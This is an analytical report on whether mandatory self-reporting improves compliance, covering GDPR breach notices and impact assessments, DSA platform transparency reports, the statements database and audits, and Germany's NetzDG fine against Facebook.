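The authorities had asked for a less drastic change. They wanted organisations to keep notifying them of risky processing, such as credit scoring or the use of genetic data, and to give more meaningful details. They also worried that organisations would make less effort to comply if they no longer had to notify anyone.

### Records and impact assessments

The written record that Article 30 of the GDPR requires contains much of what organisations used to put on the old form, but the authority sees it only on request. This saves both sides the work of filing. But the authority has no overview of who is doing what, so it has to rely on complaints, news stories or breach notices to decide whom to ask.

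Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before riskier processing starts. A shop that wants to use facial recognition to spot known thieves, for example, must describe the system, explain why it is needed and why less intrusive measures would not be enough, assess the risks to customers, and set out how it will reduce them. It has to consult the authority only if the risk would still be high after those steps. If the shop decides it has dealt with the risk, it can go ahead without showing the assessment to anyone outside.

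This gives the shop a reason to reach a convenient conclusion. noyb, a campaign group in Vienna, reports in *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) that 82% of privacy professionals at organisations that decide how to use personal data said risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. Respondents also rated impact assessments as a lot of work for limited protection. noyb concludes that organisations use risk assessments to justify what they already want to do.

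That would be symbolic compliance, but the survey does not quite establish it, because an assessment can have a predetermined outcome and still improve a project. For example, the shop's managers might always have intended to install the cameras, but agreed during the assessment to delete the images after a day. To measure the assessments' effect, researchers would need to compare the plans before and after them.

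The sample is also a problem because noyb recruited respondents through its social media accounts and newsletter, so people who share its criticisms may have been more likely to answer. It received 1,190 responses in July 2025 and analysed 510, excluding people who had skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR. Most respondents worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. However, many were data protection officers, who advise on compliance and have little reason to belittle their own work, which makes their criticism of impact assessments more credible.

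Somewhat more of the professionals in noyb's survey found Article 30 records useful than did not. They considered the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data much more useful. This fits the theory that outside readers matter, but the professionals were judging the benefits to other people, and noyb accepts that those people might disagree.

Official surveys may have the opposite bias, because a data protection officer may well be more guarded about an employer when answering a regulator than when answering a campaign group. The data protection authorities conducted one such survey for *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party.

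The Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR focuses on helping organisations comply. In its report, which appears on EU Monitor, the Commission calls for more support for small businesses, clearer guidance from authorities and more consistent enforcement across the EU. To inform the review, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) carried out qualitative research on data protection authorities, published as *GDPR Report 2024* (2024). Such research can explain why authorities struggle to supervise companies, but it cannot measure how much safer personal data has become.

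Impact assessments may become more useful if authorities read them. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports that authorities criticised ineffective assessments during 2025. The firm expects authorities to make poor assessments an enforcement priority and to treat them as grounds for heavier penalties. Organisations would then have more reason to take the assessments seriously, although some might improve only the writing.

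### What breach notices reveal

Breach notices are the main self-reports that authorities receive under the GDPR without asking for them. Authorities in the 27 EU countries, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein received an average of 443 a day in the year to 27 January 2026, by DLA Piper's count, up 22% from 363 a day the year before.

We can't tell from the increase whether security got worse. DLA Piper suggests that cyber-attacks became more common, but also that news coverage and new laws on reporting incidents made organisations more aware of the duty. A year earlier, when the numbers were growing slowly, DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) suggested that organisations had become wary of reporting because of the fines and claims that might follow. The counts are consistent with all these explanations. If a country had 1,000 breaches one year and 800 the next, but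 organisations reported 300 the first year and 400 the second, the official figure would rise by a third while breaches fell by a fifth.

Germany, the Netherlands, France and Poland account for almost four fifths of the increase. DLA Piper did not yet have full 2025 figures for several countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, so it extrapolated from part of the year. The overall rise is therefore less certain than the exact percentage suggests.

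The differences between countries are much larger than the change over time.

| Country | Notices, year to January 2026 | Notices, previous year | Notices per 100,000 people, latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 33,471 | 223.79 |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 7,165 | 167.12 |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 5,730 | 112.86 |
| Germany | 34,467 | 27,829 | 40.97 |
| France | 9,335 | 4,377 | 13.65 |
| Spain | 3,033 | 2,989 | 6.42 |
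| Italy | 2,465 | 2,400 | 4.04 |
| Romania | 249 | 61 | 1.37 |

The same rule applies in all eight countries, yet Dutch organisations file about 160 times as many breach notices per person as Romanian ones. At the Dutch rate, Italy would have had more than 136,000 notices instead of 2,465. Dutch organisations are very unlikely to lose data that much more often, so many breaches in Italy and Romania almost certainly go unreported.

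We cannot work out from these figures how many breaches go unreported. Some Dutch notices may concern trivial mistakes, such as an email to the wrong address, that organisations elsewhere reasonably consider too minor to report. Ireland's total probably includes breaches that affected people in other countries, because many multinationals have their European headquarters there. A better test would start from breaches that came to light in other ways, such as when criminals published stolen files, and check whether the organisations had reported them.

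Organisations have financial reasons not to report breaches. A notice can lead to an investigation, and recent court rulings have made it easier for the people affected to claim compensation. In September 2025 the EU's top court ruled that fear or annoyance can count as damage if claimants prove that they felt it and that the breach caused it. England's Court of Appeal has likewise accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count, even without evidence that anyone else saw the data. Ireland's Supreme Court, however, expects awards for distress to be "very, very modest", so compensation claims may do little more to deter reporting there.

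Authorities also need other sources of information. Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined a telecommunications company €30 million for weak checks on who could access customers' accounts. The company had not notified the commissioner of any breach, and the investigation began with outside information. Such weaknesses can exist for years before they cause a reportable breach.

### Breach laws and identity theft in the United States

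The GDPR began to apply across the EU on a single day, so its effect on security is hard to isolate. American states adopted breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, which lets researchers compare states that had such a law with those that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared US states with and without breach disclosure laws, using identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. An earlier version of the study found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*.

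A real effect would have been easy to miss. Data breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, with the rest due to things like stolen wallets. If the laws had prevented a tenth of the thefts that breaches caused, total identity theft would have fallen by no more than 3.5%. The FTC's figures also count only the thefts that victims report. People notified of a breach may check their accounts more carefully and report more thefts, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

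Even a clear fall in identity theft would not show that companies had improved their security. Customers who learn of a breach can cancel their cards or watch their bank statements, and this could prevent theft even if the company changed nothing. Lawmakers might be satisfied with that result, but it would come from a change in customers' behaviour rather than the company's.

Researchers still disagree about whether breach notification laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled", and Kesari (2024) notes that legal scholars are pessimistic. Kesari thinks earlier research paid too little attention to differences between the laws. Some require companies to inform a regulator as well as their customers, some let victims sue, and some apply only if the company thinks harm is likely enough. If only the strictest laws worked, a study that averaged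 the effects of all of them could find almost no effect.

Kesari sorts state breach notification laws by their features and uses a method called synthetic control, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. The method compares each state that has a new law with a combination of states that don't, weighted to match the first state's earlier trend in identity theft. This is often fairer than comparing California, say, with a simple average of much smaller states. The method still relies on identity theft reports, so the results can be affected by victims who come forward only because they received a letter.

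The American results apply only loosely to Europe. American laws mainly require companies to tell the people affected, who can then protect themselves. Under the GDPR, companies must tell people about a breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk to them, and most of the notices in DLA Piper's figures may have gone only to the authority. Such notices can improve security only if the authority acts on them or if preparing them leads companies to fix the problem.

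### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would set a 96-hour deadline for breach notices and raise the threshold for them, so that organisations would notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. They would file a common form through a single EU portal, which would pass it on to every authority entitled to receive it.

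The main arguments for the change are that it would save money and free regulators' attention. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. A company that suffers a cyber-attack may currently have to report it separately under data protection, cybersecurity and financial rules, and a single form would be simpler. According to DLA Piper, authorities receive so many notices that they want to concentrate on serious incidents. The Dutch authority receives more than 100 a day, so it can hardly investigate each one.

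Data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026, but opposed some other parts of the package, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Their support is some evidence in favour of the two changes, since they are the ones who would lose the information, but the changes would also reduce their workload.

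noyb objects that breach notices are not a major burden in the first place. Professionals in its survey ranked them fairly low for workload and reasonably high for usefulness, so the saving may be smaller than the Commission hopes. The longer deadline may matter even less. White & Case (2026) quotes the lawyer Hickman as saying that it will make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports will still be brief and the details will follow later.

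More seriously, the higher threshold would make companies' own judgements of risk harder to check. Today, a clinic that loses a laptop with patient files and considers the risk moderate must still tell the authority, which can disagree and order the clinic to warn the patients. Under the proposal, the clinic would not have to tell the authority or the patients. Its managers would have good reason to decide that the risk was not high, much as privacy professionals say happens with risk assessments. If lawmakers keep the GDPR's requirement that organisations record every breach internally, authorities could inspect a random sample of these records to catch self-serving judgements.

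The change would also make breach counts from before and after it hard to compare. If three quarters of notices concern breaches below the new threshold, the official count will fall by 75% even if security stays the same. Authorities could reduce this problem by publishing separate figures for high-risk breaches before the rule changes, to provide a baseline for later counts.

In May 2025 the Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping internal records under Article 30, except for high-risk processing. The current exemption, for organisations with fewer than 250 employees, does not cover regular processing such as running a payroll, so most small companies probably still have to keep records. noyb expects the change to have little effect. It found that 43% of its respondents at companies with fewer than 250 employees said they spend more than a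 fifth of their time on records, and takes this as a sign that small companies keep records even when they do not have to. If most of them do have to, a broader exemption could lead many to stop.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment (Turki, *Digitaler Omnibus*, 2026), so there is no thorough official estimate of what the public would lose if authorities received fewer notices. Member states also disagree about the portal. Luxembourg warns in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that an open-source reporting system suggested by Estonia could force countries to rebuild national systems that already work.

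National governments agreed on their negotiating position on the proposal on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament, where opposing camps were far from agreement earlier in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). In early December the proposal was not yet law, and organisations still had 72 hours to report a breach.

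## Checks on the reports platforms file under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders can rarely test a GDPR breach notice, because it usually goes to a single authority. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms describe their moderation in two public records that anyone can compare. Researchers have done so since late 2023 and have repeatedly found contradictions. The largest platforms must also assess their own risks and pay for an independent audit. It is much less clear whether any of this has changed how platforms moderate.

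### How one removed post enters two records

Suppose Instagram's software detects a nude photo and removes it without human involvement. Under Article 17, Instagram must send the user a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to the Commission's database. The copy records which rule the photo broke, what Instagram did, when the user posted the photo and when Instagram acted. It also records whether software detected the photo and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or manual.

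The same removal should add one to both the total for nudity removals and the total for automated removals in Instagram's next six-monthly moderation report, which the DSA calls a transparency report.

If Instagram removes 10,000 such photos in six months, the report should give that total and the database should contain 10,000 matching statements. A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong, or that the two cover different things. A match shows that the records are consistent but not that they are correct, because Instagram writes both and could make the same mistake in each. The statements also contain nothing that would let a researcher find the photo, so nobody outside the company can check whether the photo broke the rules. Outsiders also cannot check how many similar photos the software missed.

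### The first tests

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues) analysed 131 million statements that very large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. The statements came from online shops, app stores and social media, with more than half from Google Shopping.

The DSA requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons, but most filled the main explanatory field with stock text. Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5%, stating that it had investigated on its own initiative. Only AliExpress regularly described individual cases, mostly in Chinese. A platform can therefore file millions of statements without explaining why it removed a particular post.

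The study's figures on response times are weak evidence that platforms became faster. Platforms took an average of 458 days to act on content posted before the database opened on 25 September 2023, and 3.9 days on content posted afterwards. Kaushal and colleagues suggest that preparation for the DSA may be one reason for the difference. But there would have been a large gap even if platforms had changed nothing, because the sample ended 64 days after the database opened. Nothing in the newer group could have been more than 64 days old, while the older group included posts from years earlier.

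In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own moderation reports. X had the most serious contradictions. Its report covered 54 days and listed about 56,000 actions on posts, 36.5% automated, and about 2 million on accounts, 74.3% automated. Over the 100 days, however, X filed only 466,400 statements and marked every one as manual.

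X also reported that it had always acted on the day the content appeared, which is hard to believe if people made every decision without software. In its statements, 99.8% of its decisions concerned synthetic media, such as deepfakes, whereas in its report, 95% of its actions on accounts were against spam and platform manipulation.

Other mismatches were smaller or had more innocent explanations. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals were automated, compared with 95% in its statements, but the report covered only one month. Snapchat attributed a few hundred statements to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content, before any authority had appointed one. It had probably confused them with an internal programme of the same name.

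Meta's reports describe software that removes posts automatically when its confidence score is high enough, yet Meta's statements for Facebook and Instagram did not mark any decision as fully automated. Meta may have reasoned that people check the software's accuracy afterwards. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reasoning because nobody is involved in the removal itself.

The Commission, which designed the database, is partly to blame. Platforms that suspended an account could not record the account as the target, so many chose "other" and typed their own label. No social media platform recorded the language of the content, presumably because the field was optional.

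The database has still let outsiders establish things they could not before. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements and found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area. Papaevangelou and Votta also see the discovery of X's contradictions as a sign of the database's potential, since nobody could have noticed them if X had published only one record.

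The moderation reports also became more informative. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) compared the reports of 19 large services before and after the DSA's rules took effect. Afterwards, services broke down their decisions by type of violation and restriction, and stated how many moderators they had for each EU language. Some disclosure became narrower, however, as Google and Meta reported no government requests to remove content, perhaps because they had reclassified such requests. The DSA probably caused much of the added detail, but more detailed reports do not show that platforms moderated differently.

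### A year later, during an election

If public scrutiny improves reports, the statements should have improved as researchers published their criticisms. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Transparency Falls Short* by comparing the first 100 days of statements with 573 million from July to October 2024. They found almost no overall improvement. Platforms gave the vaguest available reason, "scope of platform service", in an average of 42.7% of statements at the start and 41.0% a year later. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

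The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its moderation, but X still marked 99% of its statements as manual. In more than 12,000 of TikTok's statements for one day, about 0.1% of the total, the platform appeared to have moderated content before anyone had posted it. A simple automatic check would have caught the error.

Three of the main studies of the database share several authors, so they are not fully independent. But the data are public, and Kaushal and colleagues, a separate group, also found that X never reported automated detection.

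The same study provides a rare check on whether platforms did what they reported. Several platforms stated in their risk assessments that they had introduced special measures for the European Parliament election in June 2024. Tessa and colleagues looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion statements from March to October. The number of statements from most platforms grew only slightly faster around the election. The researchers could link only one of the largest spikes to the election. It came in September, when LinkedIn removed a batch of comments as election misinformation, weeks after users had posted them.

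The platforms may still have acted in ways the totals don't show. Extra staff or fact-checkers might improve decisions without increasing their number, and steps that prevent harmful posts from appearing produce no statements. Even a large increase in election removals could be too small to notice in the totals. TikTok filed about 2.6 million statements a day in this period, so another 10,000 removals a day would have raised its total by less than 0.4%. The database has a specific category for harm to elections and public debate, but researchers cannot pick out such removals if a platform files them under "scope of platform service". LinkedIn's removals were visible because it used the specific category.

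### Instagram's account terminations

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the number of accounts Instagram reported terminating with the number of matching statements in the database. Instagram's first report mostly covered a period before the database existed, so only the next three allow a fair comparison.

| Instagram's moderation report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
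|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | 41% lower |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | 30% lower |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | 28% higher |

If Instagram had been hiding terminations from the database, we would expect the gap to stay in the same direction. The reversal makes careless counting, different definitions or late filing more likely. Over all three periods combined, the database total is 12.5% lower than the reports' total, a much smaller gap than in any single period, which is consistent with late filing. Instagram's reports also count terminated accounts, whereas its statements often refer to restricted ones.

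The reports are also hard to compare over time. Instagram reported removing 76.3 million pieces of content in its first report and 6.8 million in its fourth, a fall of 91%. The reports do not explain the fall, which could mean that Instagram had become much more lenient, that users were behaving better, or that Instagram had changed how it counts. Spam was not a category in the first report but accounted for 29.6 million removals in the second. User notices about illegal content also halved between the third and fourth reports, so the fourth may cover a shorter period.

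Sekwenz and colleagues quote a risk assessment in which Meta acknowledges that its internal measures do not always match the DSA's templates. They also report that Meta compiled some statements afterwards from system logs rather than directly from moderators' work. This could explain many of the mismatches without any intention to mislead, but it makes the database unreliable as a live record of Instagram's decisions.

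### What the common template fixed

The common template for moderation reports, in force since July 2025, uses the same categories as the database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says that this will help people find mismatches between the reports and the database.

In May 2026, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci published *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, which compared the eight largest social media platforms' first reports on the new template with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions the platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms, and its two columns should be equal.

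| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The report and database counts agree to within 10% for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts. For Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube's user content, the report gives more than 25 times as many actions as the database. Labelling explains part of the gap for Snapchat, because Snapchat attributed 1.76 million statements in the database to notices of illegal content but listed only 2,961 actions of that kind in its report. But Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements of all kinds, so most of the 19.79 million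 actions in its report have no statement.

X files statements only about illegal content, even though Article 17 also covers breaches of a platform's own terms. It filed almost none in the first 56 days of the period. After that, it typically took about a month to file each one, although the DSA requires platforms to file "without undue delay". TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and typically took nearly 18 days to file each statement.

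The template improved the reports. Most platforms followed the format closely, and researchers could check much of the data by computer instead of copying it from documents. Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's reports and statements from 1 to 5. X's reports scored 4.67, tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the best score, while its statements scored 1.00. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the reports and the statements. The scores involve some judgement, but they show that judging a platform by its better record would be misleading.

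Platforms must now also report the performance of their moderation software using the same measures. Previously, Instagram reported that it reversed 8.4% of automated decisions, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6%, so nobody could tell which software was better. The template asks for accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the software catches).

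Software can be highly accurate and still miss every violation. If one video in 100 breaks the rules, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its recall, the share of violations it catches, is zero. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content and a recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, these figures mean its software missed nearly all violations, though YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way. Facebook reported perfect accuracy but a recall of only 52%. These are still the companies' own figures, but readers of the earlier reports could not have questioned the software's performance in this way.

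The new template did not fix several problems because they concern meaning rather than format. Platforms still disagree about what counts as automated. Pinterest, the most consistent platform in the 2023 study, now had the widest gap between its reports and its statements on this point. The template calls for figures on the software's performance in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of posts, so a stricter template could not have produced that information.

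Some of the reported numbers are implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Automatic checks before publication could catch such errors, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend making the checks compulsory.

### Risk assessments without measurements

A yearly risk assessment is much broader than a moderation report. Very large platforms must consider illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health and children. They must also reduce the risks they find.

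The assessments show how platforms see themselves. In those published between August 2024 and January 2025, Pinterest and LinkedIn wrote that their users do not come for politics, and they took fewer election measures than the other platforms. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which have very large audiences and allowed political advertising in the EU at the time, took the most. TikTok did not allow political adverts but introduced new automated measures for the election.

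The assessments are much less informative about whether the measures worked. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Meta's assessment for Instagram lists fact-checking partnerships, user education and software that reduces the reach of deceptive posts, but does not measure their effect. Instagram's moderation reports had no category for electoral interference, so readers could not use them to measure the effect either. An auditor could have tested a statement that the software cut views of a false claim about voting from, for example, 10 million to 2 million, but could not test a statement that the company has improved its workflow.

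Researchers could do some of this testing with platforms' internal data, which approved researchers are entitled to request under the DSA. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025), in *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, sent requests to the authorities in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and received no meaningful data. One authority rejected a request because it was not in the national language. At the time, the Commission had not yet adopted its detailed rules on access. It has since opened a portal for requests, so the result is weak evidence of how the system works now.

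### What the auditors found

Auditors have the access that researchers lack, and they must check the moderation reports, the statements and the risk assessment, among other duties. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or audit a platform to which it has sold other services in the previous 12 months.

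*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. EY carried out about half of them, and Deloitte and KPMG did most of the rest. Many of the audit firms already had business relationships with the platforms. For seven of the 19 audits, the table shows how many duties the auditor judged the platform to have met.

| Platform | Auditor | Met | Partly met | Not met | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
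|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | EY | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook | EY | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok | KPMG | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | 46 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Booking.com | Deloitte | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| X | FTI Consulting | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The auditors criticised every platform except Wikipedia, so they were tougher than the auditors in Gujarat, who passed nearly every factory when the factories paid them. Twelve of the 19 platforms fully met the basic duty to publish a moderation report. Some findings also came from real verification. At Zalando, an online clothes shop, the auditors applied the company's own method to its internal data and got numbers that differed from the published ones. Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about illegal products. YouTube had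 filed 14% of its statements later than its own four-day target.

The verdicts seem to depend partly on the auditor. All four of Deloitte's audits contained inconclusive results, but none of EY's or KPMG's did. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records, or Deloitte may have been more willing to admit it could not tell. The rules do not settle how much evidence is enough or how large an error has to be to matter, so each firm had to decide for itself. Wikipedia's perfect score is also a little odd, because it includes compliance with a reporting template that was not yet in force.

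FTI Consulting, which audited X, concluded that X fully met its duty to send statements to the database. But X's report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, while the database contained no automated statements from X. FTI seems to have checked that X was sending statements, but not whether they were complete or true. It did find nine other failures, including missing error rates for X's moderation software, so it was not simply lenient. Few auditors systematically compared the reports with the database, although academics had already done so using public data.

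The DSA has no equivalent of Gujarat's random back-checks, so we cannot tell how often auditors missed something similar elsewhere. The audits were also least informative where the Commission already had concerns. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors each gave no verdict on 14 duties because the Commission was investigating them.

Under Article 37, a platform whose audit opinion is not positive has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The 2025 data show roughly what happened to some of the problems. YouTube filed its statements within about a day on average, which looks like an improvement, although a minority may still have been late. LinkedIn's auditors could not verify its 2024 report because the company had no inventory of the systems that produced it, and the company's numbers still did not match in 2025. X had received no adverse finding about the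 database, and it continued much as before.

Some platforms fixed problems before the auditors reported. Booking.com started sending statements in stages up to April 2024, and LinkedIn added adverts and user profiles in March and May of that year. The approaching audits may have encouraged these changes, but the law already required them. The changes improved reporting, but they don't show whether the platforms moderated any better.

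### Which changes came from reporting

In *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, the European Commission credits the DSA with much wider changes. It says that users of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram can turn off personalised feeds, that Snapchat, Google and Meta no longer let advertisers target children, and that several platforms have made it easier to report illegal content. These are changes in conduct, and most are easy to confirm by opening the app. But the DSA directly requires the feed option and the reporting tools, and it bans targeted adverts to children, so the platforms would have had to make these changes even if they had never filed a report.

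If reporting changed anything, it was most likely how platforms handle elections. The Commission says that platforms responded faster to warnings from authorities, increased their fact-checking and devoted more resources to the Slovak election of September 2023. Platforms must assess election risks every year, so writing the assessment may have led managers to prepare, as the internal management theory predicts.

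The Commission gives no figures, however, and it has an interest in showing that its enforcement works. The DSA also requires platforms to reduce the risks they identify, and the Commission can investigate those that don't, as it did with Facebook, Instagram and X over elections. Even if platforms did prepare better, we could not separate the effect of the report from that of these other pressures. The Slovak preparations also led to no visible change in moderation at the European election nine months later.

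In February 2026 the Commission also publicised figures on appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%. Independent dispute bodies, which the DSA also created, overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved. These reversals are a large practical benefit for the people who got their posts or accounts back.

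People are more likely to contest bad decisions, so a 30% reversal rate among contested decisions does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. If users contest 100 of them, including 30 of the mistakes, and the platform corrects those 30, it reverses 30% of contested decisions even though only 5% of all its decisions were wrong. The dispute bodies' figure is more independent, but they reviewed only about 1,800 cases, roughly one for every 90,000 decisions that users contested with the platforms.

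The total of 50 million also has no baseline. Some platforms let users appeal before the DSA, so part of the total would probably have occurred without the law. A rising reversal rate could mean either that platforms had become fairer to users who appeal or that they had become more careless in their first decisions.

Appeal rights probably account for most of whatever increase there was, but statements of reasons probably helped. They tell users that a platform has restricted a post, which users need to know before they can contest the decision, and give them a reason to argue against. This benefit comes from the message sent to the user, who has a personal stake in the decision and can appeal it. The copy in the public database plays no part in the appeal. Stock explanations weaken the benefit, because a user who learns only that a post broke the terms of service has little to argue with.

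## What happened when regulators challenged companies' reports

Unlike researchers who find contradictions in a platform's records, a regulator can fine the company. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over a half-yearly report on illegal posts. Facebook filed three reports on periods before the fine and several on later periods, so we can compare what it did before and after.

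### From a voluntary promise to a legal duty

In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter (now X) promised a German government task force that they would review and remove most unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint. jugendschutz.net, an organisation that works against illegal content online, tested the promise in 2016 and early 2017. According to the federal government's evaluation of the law that followed (Bundesregierung, 2020), Google's YouTube removed criminal content in 90% of cases when ordinary users complained, Facebook in 39% and Twitter in 1%. When jugendschutz.net complained about the same content in its own name, the companies removed nearly all of it. A company's own total of complaints and removals would not have shown this difference.

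Parliament responded in June 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act, known as the NetzDG. It applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and covered 22 criminal offences, such as incitement to hatred. After a complaint, a network had to remove obviously unlawful content within 24 hours and other unlawful content generally within seven days.

From 2018, networks also had to publish a report in German twice a year. The law required each report to include the number of complaints, how many led to removal, how long removal took and who handled the complaints. Because the reporting duty came with a duty to remove content, better moderation after 2018 would be weak evidence that reporting worked.

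### The 886 complaints

For the first half of 2018, Facebook counted 886 complaints about 1,704 pieces of content in its first report. Twitter counted 264,818 complaints, and YouTube counted complaints about 214,827 pieces of content. Even Change.org, a petition site, had 1,257. These figures come from the German government's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), an answer to questions from members of parliament.

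Facebook's total was low because it counted only complaints made through its NetzDG form (Facebook, 2018). Users had to find this form through the site's legal notice or help pages and say which section of the criminal code the post had broken. A separate button next to each post let them report breaches of Facebook's own rules, the Community Standards, but the total left those reports out. YouTube and Twitter had built the legal complaint into their ordinary reporting menus.

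This design affected moderation as well as the count. If a user pressed the ordinary button to report a post that was illegal in Germany but allowed under Facebook's rules, Facebook would check the post only against its own rules and leave it up. If the user found and used the form, Facebook would also check the post against German law and block it in Germany.

### How the gap came to light

Facebook also published a Community Standards Enforcement Report on how it applied its own rules. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, explains that the Federal Office concluded from discrepancies between the two reports that the NetzDG report was incomplete. The discrepancies could not show exactly how many complaints were missing, because many posts that break Facebook's rules are legal in Germany. Researchers later made much the same kind of comparison using platforms'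 DSA records.

The Office also faulted Facebook for not clearly explaining how it organised its complaint handling or whether it told complainants the reasons for its decisions.

Facebook replied, with some justification, that the law was unclear. The Office accepted that the law did not expressly forbid two separate channels, and the government's evaluation later suggested clarifying the definition of a complaint. In the Office's view, a complaint about content that was illegal under the NetzDG normally counted whichever button the user had pressed, unless users could easily see that the button would not lead to a legal check and could easily find another that would. Facebook may therefore have accurately counted the complaints that came through its form, but the Office objected that this category was too narrow.

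### The fine and the appeal

The fine came a year after the report. The maximum fine for breaches of the law is €50 million, according to a statement from the Office published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Drabiniok, however, gives a maximum of €5 million for an inaccurate or incomplete report. The lower limit probably applies to individuals and the higher one to companies. If so, Facebook paid at most 4% of what the Office could have demanded.

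Facebook said the notice contained "some helpful new guidance", according to the broadcaster VOA. It planned to appeal, then drop the appeal and make the necessary changes once it had resolved the issue with the authorities. Peukert (2022) reports in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* that the case was still pending in October 2021, more than two years after the fine, so any changes Facebook made in that time came before a final ruling on what the law required.

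### What changed in later reports

The table shows how many complaints six networks reported under the NetzDG. Facebook and Instagram counted each form as one complaint even if it listed several posts, whereas YouTube counted each post. The Office issued its fine at the start of the second half of 2019.

| Half-year | Facebook | Instagram | Reddit | TikTok | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
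| First, 2018 | 886 | None listed | None listed | None listed | 264,818 | 214,827 |
| Second, 2018 | 500 | None listed | None listed | None listed | 256,462 | 250,957 |
| First, 2019 | 674 | 146 | 173 | None listed | 496,346 | 304,425 |
| Second, 2019 | 3,087 | 365 | 166 | 1,050 | 843,527 | 277,478 |
| First, 2020 | 4,292 | 2,025 | 269 | 141,830 | 765,715 | 388,824 |
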